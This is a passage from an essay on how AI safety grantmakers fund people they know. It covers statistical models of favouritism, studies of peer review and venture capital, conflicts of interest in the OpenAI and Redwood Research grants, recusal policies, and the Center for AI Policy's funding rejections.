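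When applicants seek another grant, funders can judge them by their earlier work. In a list of cases that Zhang published, the most common reason for refusal was that the fund had already paid for some of the applicant's research and found the results mediocre. Good results make further funding more likely. The ARM Fund team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, at a time when other funders were sceptical of such work. It did so partly to learn whether the approach could succeed, and has kept funding Miles since. Newcomers can become known to funders this way without socialising with them, but only if they get a first grant.

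### What other funders already know

Grantmakers also need contacts to avoid funding projects that other grantmakers have rejected with good reason. If a well-known project still lacks money, it may be a good opportunity that others have missed, or better-informed funders may have turned it down. Economists call this problem adverse selection. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* compares it to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. A donor's money makes the most difference when nobody else will fund a project, but other funders' refusals are also a reason to doubt it.

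Zhang's anonymised cases from 2023 show what a donor without contacts can miss. One LTFF manager had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang's inquiries then raised enough doubts about the person's integrity to rule out a grant. In another case, a different funder warned of serious professional failings in a sensitive field. Several donors told one manager that they had paid for projects quickly because they were confident the LTFF would have funded them, but the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

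The usual remedy is to ask the other funders. By 2023, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year. Manifund, which prized speed, had checked with other funders on only two of its first 20 or so grants. Checking delays a decision until the slowest person has replied.

Asking around can also spread mistakes. Zhang once hesitated to fund an applicant because of some minor warning signs, then found that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became fairly sure that the feared problems had not occurred. If the other grantmaker had called Zhang first, the applicant might have received neither grant. Zhang acknowledged that funders who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same errors.

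A commenter objected that many of the judgements in these cases were subjective and that other funders should make their own. Otherwise, an acquaintance's low opinion of someone's research could pass privately between funders without the applicant having a chance to respond. Zhang agreed in part, saying that funders should judge published work for themselves but share an outside expert's verdict on an unfamiliar field and any concerns about character. Sharing concerns about fraud and broken promises is sensible, but sharing an expert's verdict is riskier because one badly chosen expert could lead several funders to reject the same applicant.

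### Too few people to check strangers

An argument that EA was "vetting-constrained" drew wide attention in 2019. The movement had billions of dollars and many able people who could not find jobs in it, and the argument's author guessed that 10 to 20 young organisations could use both. The author thought two explanations were probably both partly true: grantmakers had judged these organisations too weak, or they lacked the time to evaluate them and gave to established groups as the safer choice. One new organisation had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer and admitted that it could not review the application properly.

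A Meta Fund manager disagreed, at least about community projects. The fund had time to spare after its first open round. It funded about a quarter of the applications and confidently dismissed about half, and closer study of the rest mostly confirmed the manager's first impressions. The manager thought good projects were scarce, as were the outreach and mentoring needed to produce them. Another grantmaker took a middle position, saying that funders had already picked the easy cases and that the remaining ones needed more work, sometimes because nobody knew the people involved.

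The staff shortage looks more serious in AI safety now because budgets have grown so quickly. In March 2026, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker had regularly seen proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected, or wait too long, because there weren't enough staff. The grantmaker spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but even twice as many people would be few for the more than $1 billion they were expected to direct in 2026.

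The LTFF's outgoing lead was less convinced that more hours of evaluation would help much. The lead thought that the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others underrate, and that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend too little time on the work itself. Habryka holds a similar view.

### Why a fair grantmaker might fund acquaintances more often

The defenders' best argument is a simple statistical model in which the grantmaker shows no favouritism and acquaintances are no better than strangers. The only difference is that the grantmaker knows more about the acquaintances.

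We model an applicant's true quality, q, as normally distributed across all applicants, with mean 0 and variance 1. The grantmaker sees only a signal, s = q + e, where e is a random error with mean 0 and variance v. The signal represents everything the grantmaker has learned from the proposal, references and past contact.

Signals vary between applicants because of differences in quality, which have variance 1, and error, which has variance v. Quality therefore accounts for a fraction 1/(1+v) of the variation, and the best estimate of an applicant's quality is the signal divided by (1+v). This moves every estimate towards the average, especially when the signal is unreliable.

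Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for people the grantmaker knows well and 1.5 for strangers. Squaring these gives v = 0.25 and v = 2.25. If an acquaintance and a stranger both send a signal of 2, the best estimates are 2/1.25 = 1.6 for the acquaintance and 2/3.25 = 0.62 for the stranger. If the funding bar is 1, only the acquaintance gets a grant. The stranger may be just as good, but the grantmaker has more reason to think the stranger's high signal was luck.

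An acquaintance needs a signal of 1.25 to reach the bar, and a stranger needs 3.25. Signals have a standard deviation of √(1+v), which is 1.12 for acquaintances and 1.80 for strangers. Strangers therefore send extreme signals more often, but not often enough to offset their higher threshold, which is 1.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.12 for acquaintances. If signals are normally distributed, 13.2% of acquaintances and 3.6% of strangers reach the bar, so the grantmaker funds acquaintances at almost four times the rate of strangers.

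This is a strong reply to anyone who infers favouritism from success rates alone, but good applicants whom the funder doesn't know are still at a disadvantage. An outstanding applicant with a true quality of exactly 2 gets funding 93% of the time as an acquaintance and 20% of the time as a stranger.

The strength of the reply depends on how high the bar is. The LTFF funded 30% of its applications in the year to March 2023. If half of its applicants had been acquaintances and half strangers, with the same errors as above, a bar of about 0.36 would have produced that rate. At that bar, the grantmaker would have funded 34% of acquaintances and 26% of strangers, a much smaller gap.

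When a programme accepts more than half its applicants, the gap reverses and strangers do better, because the bar is below the average applicant and strangers are assumed to be close to average. So in this model, better information about equally good people cannot explain why CEA's Community Building Grants accepted 70% of the applicants its head had already spoken to and only 50% of the others. The known applicants may have been stronger, perhaps because the head had encouraged promising people to apply. Favouritism or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the difference.

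The model also treats each extra unit of quality as equally valuable, whereas many of these funders believe in hits-based giving, the idea that a few great successes make up for many failures. Suppose instead that each extra unit of quality multiplies a grant's value by about 2.7, and that the bar is the value of a project known to have a quality of 1. Uncertainty now helps strangers, because a great success would gain more than a failure would lose. The required best estimate of quality falls to 0.90 for acquaintances and 0.65 for strangers, and the share funded becomes 16% of acquaintances and 12% of strangers. The original model is therefore a weak explanation for a fourfold gap if the funder believes in hits-based giving.

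The defenders reply that some grants do harm. A project might speed up dangerous AI research or give a dishonest person influence, and the ARM Fund tries to screen out large risks of this kind. If bad outcomes can be as extreme as good ones, uncertainty is no longer an advantage. This is a good reason to be cautious about a stranger who wants to run a sensitive political campaign, but a weak reason to refuse a stranger four months' pay to study how language models work.

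The size of a funder's error in judging strangers also depends partly on how much effort it makes to learn about them. If a paid trial or an independent expert reduced the standard deviation of that error from 1.5 to 1.0, the share of strangers funded in the original model would rise from 3.6% to 7.9%. Whether such a check is worth paying for depends on its cost and on the value of the projects the funder would otherwise have rejected.

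### Adding favouritism, and how to detect it

Now suppose the grantmaker likes acquaintances and, perhaps without noticing, funds them whenever their estimated quality exceeds 0.7. Strangers still need 1.

| Applicants | Signal needed | Share funded | Average quality of funded projects | Expected quality of the weakest funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, bar of 1 | 3.25 | 3.6% | 1.22 | 1.0 |
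| Acquaintances, bar of 1 | 1.25 | 13.2% | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| Acquaintances, bar of 0.7 | 0.88 | 21.7% | 1.21 | 0.7 |

An outcome test looks for favouritism by comparing how funded projects turn out, rather than how many applicants get funded. Economists have used the same idea to study lenders. If a bank holds one group to a higher standard, the riskiest borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often than the riskiest it accepts from others. In the table, the weakest funded acquaintances do worse than the weakest funded strangers only when the grantmaker has applied a lower standard to acquaintances.

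Detecting favouritism requires comparing the weakest funded projects in each group, because averages mislead. If acquaintances and strangers face the same bar, funded acquaintances do better on average, 1.45 against 1.22, since the grantmaker can identify the best of them more reliably. If the grantmaker favours acquaintances, the averages are almost identical, so a funder who compared only averages would wrongly conclude that it had treated everyone alike.

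A test can fail even if no one meant to help a friend. Suppose a grantmaker believes the error in their signals about acquaintances has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1.0. They will fund an acquaintance with a signal of 1.25, whose expected quality is only 0.63. This overconfidence has roughly the same effect here as a deliberate favour, and is unfair to strangers in the same way.

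The Long-Term Future Fund's records would suit this test better than most, because the test depends on projects near the funding threshold. The fund scored only those projects carefully, since its managers mainly wanted to know whether a project would pass. An analyst could take grants that barely passed, separate them by whether a manager had already known the applicant, and ask reviewers who knew neither the scores nor the prior relationships to judge the results.

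The samples would still be small. With 30 such grants in each group, the difference in average quality would have a standard error of about 0.17, even if the reviewers judged quality perfectly, so a true gap of 0.3 could easily be mistaken for chance. With 100 in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.09, which is small enough to detect that gap, but a fund making 263 grants a year would need several years to collect that many close decisions.

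Measuring the results is harder still. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* notes that impact in this area is hard to measure, although the charity had reviewed the LTFF in 2023 and chosen to rely on it for its recommendations. Some convenient measures, such as whether an applicant later gets another grant or a job at a respected organisation, would also hide favouritism, because the people who favoured an acquaintance the first time may be helping them again.

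### Studies of other funders

Results are easier to count in medical research and venture capital, so studies of those fields have been able to separate the information a funder gains from knowing an applicant from the bias it creates. Danielle Li examined more than 90,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

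Applicants close to reviewers might be stronger as well as more favored. To separate the two effects, Li compared applicants to the same committee who had equal numbers of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones, who had more influence than reviewers who came for a single meeting. Li judged the quality of both funded and rejected proposals by tracing publications on the proposed topic from around the time of the review. NIH proposals usually rest on substantial early results, which researchers tend to publish whether or not they win the grant.

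Because of bias, an additional permanent reviewer close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 2%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would have. But committees were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in fields close to their members' own. On balance, the reviewers' information improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, and Li estimated that ignoring these relationships would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2–3%.

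This is the best evidence that excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant can make grants worse. It supports using reviewers who know the subject more than using the applicant's friends, because a scientist can cite someone they have never met, and NIH rules already excluded close collaborators and colleagues from the same institution. AI safety funders could copy parts of the method where research leads to papers. This would be much harder for a lobbying campaign or a student's first months in the field, which may produce nothing comparable to count.

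Knowing a subject can also make a reviewer harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a medical school. Each of 142 expert evaluators scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without seeing the applicants' names. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones.

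Because the names were hidden, the experiment cannot show how friendship affects scores, but it suggests that knowing the field and knowing the applicant may have opposite effects. If so, an expert on an AI safety panel could be too hard on a stranger's proposal in the expert's own speciality and too easy on a friend's proposal outside it. The penalty for novelty is also a worry for those who hope outsiders will bring the field new ideas. This design would be easier to use in AI safety than Li's because it does not require waiting for results, and the LTFF received nearly six times as many applications in a year as the experiment used. But if a fund hid names permanently, its managers would lose much of the information about character and ability that they relied on.

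*The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) examines how ties between co-investors affect venture capital investments, using data on about 3,500 venture capitalists and nearly 12,000 companies over three decades. Investors were more likely to team up if they had attended the same university, worked for the same employer or belonged to the same ethnic group. Investments by such pairs were roughly a fifth less likely to succeed, and the difference was largest for young companies. Pairs did better when both investors had a mark of ability, such as a degree from a top university.

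The study's title is a little misleading, because the study measured shared backgrounds between pairs of investors, not friendships between them or ties to founders. The nearest parallel in AI safety is therefore a panel of similar evaluators, and even that is a rough one. Gompers and colleagues attributed most of the loss to poor decisions after the investment, when venture capitalists often help run the company. Grantmakers usually supervise small grants to individuals much less closely, so similar evaluators would have fewer chances to do this kind of damage. The risk is greater when a grantmaker helps start an organisation, recruits its founder and continues to advise it.

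## Friendships, shared homes and romantic ties, and the rules for them

A grantmaker who helps a friend start an organisation and then recommends funding it has a conflict of interest, even if the organisation is excellent. Such conflicts are common in the Bay Area network because grantmakers often share offices or homes with applicants, or date them.

Many of these ties are indirect. An applicant may employ the grantmaker's housemate, or compete for donations with a project run by the grantmaker's partner. A past quarrel or breakup with the grantmaker can also count against an applicant. Applicants may find it hard to refuse a date with someone who influences whether they get paid next year. Ordinary workplace rules cover a manager who gives a contract to a brother's company. A 2023 review of conflict-of-interest policies, part of a project on reforms in effective altruism, pointed out that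 such rules do not fit a grantmaker whose whole social community sees them as a source of money.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case is a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the grant and ends by disclosing the personal relationships involved. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

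OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

The relationships that created the conflict of interest were also part of Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant. It wanted to work closely with a company or laboratory at the forefront of AI research, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It based that judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also expected to communicate more easily with OpenAI because they already had informal relationships and were both in San Francisco.

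Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders and consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Open Philanthropy does not mention anyone recusing themselves, though someone may have. Recusal would have been awkward for Karnofsky, because his own staff would then have had to judge his housemates' employer. A commenter in a later discussion argued that a strong conflict should disqualify everyone who reports to the conflicted person, leaving the decision to outside reviewers. That would have been a real safeguard in 2017, although the reviewers would have been judging a plan to put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

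Open Philanthropy argued that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. The grant's defenders can point out that OpenAI did become one of the most important AI companies. That does not show that the board seat made OpenAI safer, and some critics think the grant helped a company that later contributed to an arms race in language models. A funder with no friends at OpenAI could have made the same forecast, though it might have found such a close partnership harder to arrange. Open Philanthropy had a serious conflict of interest, but the case cannot show whether it would have decided differently without one.

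### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed relevant relationships in its public descriptions of grants. That month, the GitHub user riceissa (2017) compiled a table of which grants carried such a disclosure. Six of the 11 grants for AI risk did, compared with four of 46 for animal welfare and six of 64 for criminal justice reform. The six AI grants made up 83% of the money for AI risk, but the grant to OpenAI alone made up 69%. Without that grant, those with disclosures made up 46% of the remaining money.

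The difference between six in 11 and roughly one in 11 is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the idea that AI safety was an unusually close-knit field, at least in 2017. But the table records only whether a disclosure existed. Some of the ties may have been professional, and the staff who handled AI grants may have been more willing than other staff to disclose ties. The figures also do not include how many rejected applicants had ties, so they cannot show whether a tie improved anyone's chances.

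Nobody could compile the same table from Open Philanthropy's later grants. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the funder generally stopped publishing relationships in August 2017 and removed most old disclosures from its website, because it had come to think that some needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few disclosures that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. Staff still had to tell the people who approved grants about any relevant relationship.

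Public disclosures can reveal who is dating whom, so privacy is a real concern. A critic replied that without disclosures, outsiders have to assume that any given decision may have been biased. The critic compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, whose few owners can ask for whatever details they want, and the LTFF to a listed company, whose many small donors depend on public information. This comparison was a fair defence of Open Philanthropy when it mainly advised Moskovitz and Tuna, but it is weaker now that the same staff advise many other donors, unless those donors can also see the disclosures.

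### Redwood Research and its main funder

In 2023, an anonymous group published a critique of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory that then ran the Constellation office. Redwood had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly a third of it for Constellation. The group argued that poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much. When Redwood received its first grant, $10 million in 2021, it had little record beyond its founders' reputations.

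A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's board, many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and the funder paid Redwood for the space. The critique also alleged personal relationships between people at Redwood and Open Philanthropy grantmakers, without naming anyone. Redwood's chief executive replied at length to other parts of the critique, but another commenter noticed that the reply did not address conflicts of interest.

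The critics thought these ties also reduced Redwood's incentive to publish. A laboratory that needs money from strangers has to write up its results so that the strangers can judge the work, but Open Philanthropy could learn about Redwood's plans through the board and the shared office. If the critics were right, the relationship kept Open Philanthropy better informed at the expense of everyone else, including other funders that might have wanted to check its judgement.

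Someone replying to the critique pointed out that funders often take board seats in organisations they support, and that many people had blamed FTX's investors for not doing so. A similar exchange followed the 2023 review of conflict policies. One participant thought a board seat often needs no recusal, because a funder may have asked for it to supervise how its money is spent. Another agreed about such seats, but saw a difference when a charity applies to a fund where one of the charity's board members happens to work. In that case, the board member already owes loyalty to the charity when the fund decides whether to support it.

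Redwood's chief executive also agreed that the organisation had grown too quickly, and recalled that two people at Open Philanthropy had warned about this several times. This is evidence that closeness did not stop the funder from criticising Redwood. But Redwood kept expanding, which shows the limits of private advice. If the warnings came before the second $10 million grant in 2022, they did not prevent it.

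The argument over whether the grants were too large was less conclusive. The critique estimated that Redwood had about 3.5 times the annual funding of CHAI, a centre at UC Berkeley, and doubted that its output was 3.5 times as good. It acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment. Someone sympathetic to Redwood objected that the relevant question was what the money would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy had more money than it could easily spend, so other laboratories would probably not have received much more without Redwood.

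An academic who had advised Redwood answered that grantmakers' time was scarce even if money was not, and that Redwood had probably taken up more of that time than most grantees because of the board relationship. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had not yet funded some academics whom the adviser considered obvious choices. A grantmaker there replied that nobody had decided to reject these academics. The grantmaker had been busy with applicants who lost funding when FTX collapsed, and said it would have been better to contact some of the academics sooner. The exchange shows how a close relationship with one grantee could disadvantage others even if no grantmaker gives a friend a higher score, though it does not show that a personal tie caused this delay.

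### What the rules require

The LTFF made the most detailed attempt to write rules for a small community. One of its managers posted an early draft for public comment. The draft added to a general policy, also still in draft, under which managers could not propose grants to their own organisations or take part in deciding on them, except to argue against the grant. An organisation counted as a manager's own if it employed them or had done so in the past 12 months, if they sat on its board, or if it employed their partner or a close relative.

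The draft required recusal for close relatives, current romantic or sexual partners, and partners from the past year. A manager with an older romantic tie could still vote, but the fund had to make the tie public if it approved the grant. This rule applied only to substantial relationships, which the draft suggested might mean more than three dates or two weeks. The same rule covered housemates and the partners of a manager's partner.

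Managers had to disclose a close friendship with an applicant, but not an ordinary one. The draft counted a friendship as close if the two had spent about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in a small group. Managers also had to disclose past work together on any project that involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of their time. Other possible reasons to disclose included an old conflict, a large favour owed to the applicant, and a shared experience as intense as a week-long silent retreat.

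Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose all personal friendships. Others did not see why recusal was a last resort on a panel whose members lived in different places. They argued that a recused manager could still answer questions, and that the other managers would have to investigate more carefully.

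The manager who wrote the draft replied that this rarely worked in practice. Usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The whole fund could not realistically spend more than an hour discussing each grant. When the best-informed manager stepped aside, there was usually no one left to argue for the grant. Strict recusal would also penalise projects for getting to know grantmakers.

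The statistical model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much recusal can hurt an outstanding applicant. If the informed manager is recused and shares nothing, the applicant's chance of a grant drops from 93% to the 20% that a stranger would have. If the manager shares enough facts to reduce the others' error from 1.5 to 1.0, the chance is 50%. The effect of recusal therefore depends heavily on whether a recused manager can still pass on information. But the model assumes this information is accurate, and someone close to the applicant may be the least reliable judge of that.

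The LTFF ended up stricter than its draft, since by 2023 recusal usually extended to close friends.

The review published that year recommended that the rules also cover part-time and volunteer grantmakers, and suggested including people who regularly give informal opinions on applicants. It said grantmakers should disclose being friends or housemates with an applicant, but need not recuse themselves for that reason alone. To protect their privacy, they could say that they had a conflict without saying what it was. The review also advised grantmakers not to date anyone they had funded unless some time had passed and at least one of them had changed roles, so that the funding relationship no longer mattered. When a conflict existed, the applicant should be told that someone else would decide on future applications, so that no one would start or stay in a relationship for fear of losing a grant.

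Coefficient Giving relies much more on case-by-case judgement. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant relationships and updates it at least once a year. The list should include family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the other people who approve the grant about the conflict, asking an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or requiring the investigator to withdraw. The choice depends on the strength of the conflict, the risk of bias and whether another reviewer is available.

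| Tie to an applicant | LTFF's early draft | The 2023 review | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or close family | Recusal | A high-level conflict | Internal disclosure, remedy decided case by case |
| Housemate | Public disclosure | Disclosure | Not listed by name |
| Close friend | Disclosure | Disclosure | Internal disclosure, remedy decided case by case |
| Other friend | Nothing required | Disclosure | Not listed by name |

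Coefficient Giving's list does not name housemates, though its final, general category for other interests could include them. The omission is odd, since the funder's most famous disclosure was about a shared house. Disclosure, the mildest remedy, may also be weak. The funder's AI grants typically need only one approval besides the investigator's, so disclosure could mean telling a single colleague.

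An Open Philanthropy summary still online in 2025 described almost the same procedure. It gave more examples, including an investigator who handles a grant to a friend and a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The main addition since then is that Coefficient Giving generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or give feedback instead. It still allows exceptions, but a board seat like the one that came with the OpenAI grant would now go against its normal advice.

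Large foundations have rules broadly similar to Coefficient Giving's. In one online discussion, a participant checked the policies of the Gates Foundation and Carnegie and the guidance of the US National Council of Nonprofits. All three required disclosure, and recusal in some cases, but none banned grants to organisations with a personal tie to the funder. Coefficient Giving also allows such grants, but it probably has to apply its rules much more often because so many of its staff know the people they fund.

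Publishing the rules also makes them more useful to applicants. In a separate post, a community member urged EA organisations to publish their policies, so that others could borrow from them and anyone worried about a particular case could see what should have happened. The author disclosed that their spouse worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and sat on GiveWell's board, and that Open Philanthropy had funded their own employer. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, promised to publish its policy within the month and published it after some delay. But applicants can learn from a published policy only what a funder has promised. To check whether staff kept the promise, someone outside the decision would have to see the disclosures and what the funder did about them.

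### Whether rules can work in a small circle

One critic, who had turned down a part-time job as a grantmaker, doubted that any such rules could solve the problem. Many grantmakers in Berkeley rarely see people outside effective altruism, and almost anyone inside it might apply for a grant. Rules that covered friends as well as partners would therefore disrupt much of a grantmaker's social life. People who hoped to become grantmakers would have to keep their distance from potential applicants years in advance. The critic concluded that the social scene needed to become less centralised. In the meantime, the critic lived outside Berkeley and generally avoided dating within the movement.

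A calculation shows where this argument is strong. The 2025 estimate of the number of people in AI safety is roughly 1,100. If a grantmaker has 15 close friends among them, spread at random, the chance that an organisation with 20 staff employs at least one is 1 − (1 − 15/1,100)^20, or about 24%. The grantmaker could step aside in all these cases and still handle about three quarters of organisations that size.

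But grantmakers usually know people in their own speciality. If all 15 friends work in a subfield of 300 people, the chance of a conflict rises to 64%. With three grantmakers who have no friends in common, all three would have a conflict in about 26% of cases. The figure would be higher if they share friends, as people in one city often do. Recusal is therefore workable across the whole field, but in a narrow speciality it could leave no expert who is free of conflicts.

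Defenders replied that a total ban would be worse. One participant had suggested that a funder should never support an organisation that employs the partner of anyone on the funder's staff, since other funders could support it instead. Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy had about 80 staff, so a grantee would have to ask every job candidate whether they were dating any of them. Even some people who wanted stricter rules thought this would exclude too many good projects, and the participant withdrew the suggestion.

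The numbers support that objection. If a quarter of the 80 staff had partners in the field, a random organisation of 20 people would have a 31% chance of employing at least one of those partners. A narrower ban might cover only relationships between a grantee's three leaders and the ten people at the funder who worked on that subject or supervised the work. Under the same assumptions, it would rule out fewer than 1% of organisations. The real figure would probably be higher, because leaders are likely to date other leaders more often than chance would predict, and the few excluded organisations might be important ones. Nobody in the discussion firmly supported this version, but the usual objection to bans, that they would exclude too many people, is weaker against it.

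Another reply was that the critic had described relationships without showing that anyone had spent the money badly. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that governance was already very poor. But critics mostly cannot get evidence of bad spending, because the disclosures, scores and rejected applications are private.

### How well recusal works

Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release its reviewers' scores, so the two researchers went to court, which ruled that the scores were official documents, and obtained them. The study is best known for finding that reviewers rated women lower than equally productive men, but it also tested whether recusal removed the effect of personal ties.

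Five reviewers scored each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. The council recorded any tie between an applicant and a committee member and barred that member from scoring the application. Wennerås and Wold compared applicants with similar publication records, taking account of factors such as gender, field, university and committee. Applicants with a tie still scored 0.22 points higher. An applicant without one needed 67 more "impact points" to get the same score, or about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 impact points in total.

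The bonus was similar with two other measures of productivity, at 0.20 and 0.23 points. This bonus could also affect the final ranking, because the council multiplied the competence score by scores for the proposal's methods and relevance. If the tie affected only the competence score, it would have raised an average applicant's final score by about 9%.

Wennerås and Wold concluded that the supposedly neutral reviewers had raised their scores for people connected to a colleague. That is plausible, since reviewers may not want to embarrass others on their committee. But only about 14 applicants had such a tie, and the 95% confidence interval for the bonus was 29 to 105 impact points. Those applicants may also have been better in ways that their publications did not show, perhaps because they had trained in stronger laboratories. Because the study compared people with equal publication records,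 it is weaker evidence of favouritism than Li's later work on American medical grants.

A 2008 replication using newer applications for Swedish medical research grants found that applicants with a tie to a reviewer scored about 15% higher, after adjusting for differences between committees and for publication habits in different fields. The gender gap had reversed, with women now scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. After the first study, the council had replaced its board, and the new board had to report to the government every year on gender equality. If that attention helped change how reviewers treated women, similar reporting on personal ties might have reduced the bias toward applicants who had them, though two studies cannot establish that.

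These results suggest that recusal may not prevent favoritism on small AI safety panels. The Swedish bonus of 0.22 was 5.5% of the scoring scale, equivalent to 0.55 points on the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5. An effect that large would raise two managers' scores for a recused colleague's friend from 2.5 each to 3.05, enough to pass the fund's 2023 threshold of 2.9. The comparison is crude because Swedish reviewers judged different work under different rules. But LTFF managers worked together regularly, so they had at least as much reason to avoid offending one another.

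A fund could reduce this risk by having the other managers record their scores before they learn about the tie, then letting the recused manager supply facts. This would preserve some of the information that the LTFF's draft was meant to protect. If everyone on the panel already knew about the friendship, the fund would instead need a reviewer from outside the circle, even one who knew less about the applicant.

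## Shared careers and outlook among grantmakers

Grantmakers who learned to judge work in the same few organisations can all find the same kinds of work convincing, even if none of them has met the applicant. Recusal rules don't address this because they cover only ties between people. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the danger in 2016, when it wrote that its approach could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

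### How a shared background steers money

A former AI safety researcher can tell fairly quickly from a research proposal whether the experiment would work, but may have no idea whether 200 meetings with congressional staff in a year is a lot. The earlier statistical model of acquaintances and strangers also applies to familiar and unfamiliar kinds of work. With the same numbers, a grantmaker who judges research well but lobbying badly would approve research proposals at almost four times the rate of lobbying plans, even if the two were equally good on average.

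Adding reviewers helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three grantmakers each judge a lobbying plan with an error of 1.5, which the model assumed for strangers. If their errors are independent, averaging their views cuts the error to 0.87, and an outstanding plan with a true quality of 2 has a 61% chance of a grant, up from 20% with one reviewer. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, because all three had similar jobs and talk to the same colleagues, the error falls only to 1.40 and the chance rises only to 25%.

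Grantmakers in this field tend to have similar careers. According to Jason Green-Lowe, a persistent critic of this pattern, a typical grantmaker does AI safety research for a couple of years, then builds up the community or runs a small effective altruist organisation, then makes grants, and finally manages other grantmakers. They also learn the job mostly from one another. A participant in one discussion of grantmaking fellowships said that funders would happily share their reasoning with a trainee three weeks into the job, but keep it off the internet partly because a hostile journalist might comb through it.

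### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. Its initial funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. CAIP's most ambitious proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI that included tests by independent auditors. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills.

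In 2025, Green-Lowe said publicly that CAIP's usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it found more funding within 30 days. The appeal was the first of seven posts in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. CAIP had ceased operations by the time of the last post.

Green-Lowe argued in the series that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate and that this was backwards. He thought researchers had already proposed plenty of good policies, and he listed eleven that nobody had turned into detailed legislation. He had an interest in the outcome, since he wanted funders to move money to the kind of work his own organisation did, and after it closed he offered to come back if somebody paid for it. But he also published the rejections he had received, so readers can compare his account with the funders' own words.

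Open Philanthropy gave the fullest reasons. It admired CAIP's policy ideas and thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not strong enough. It doubted CAIP's political skill and thought CAIP was best at developing policy and educating officials, which an ordinary charity could do.

CAIP's legal form also made it harder to fund. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. Gifts to such groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to them. Open Philanthropy therefore set an especially high bar for these groups, several of which were competing for the same scarce money.

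The other funders explained less. Longview had found more promising policy work than its donors could fund. Macroscopic consulted its advisers and declined without giving a reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had supported CAIP more than once, but some of its recommenders came to prefer other policy groups. One of them admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) sent CAIP a standard rejection in March 2024. A year later, one of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be confusing the danger of unreliable AI in important systems with the danger of AI that deceives people and wipes them out. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, but got no direct answer.

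A different LTFF manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that CAIP was not getting good results. The manager repeatedly offered to write up these objections but never did. The criticism of CAIP's results has some weight, because someone who had worked there probably knew its weaknesses better than any other grantmaker. The general doubt about advocacy is harder to accept without an argument, because it is just the kind of outlook that Green-Lowe thought had decided the matter.

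### Counting the grantmakers

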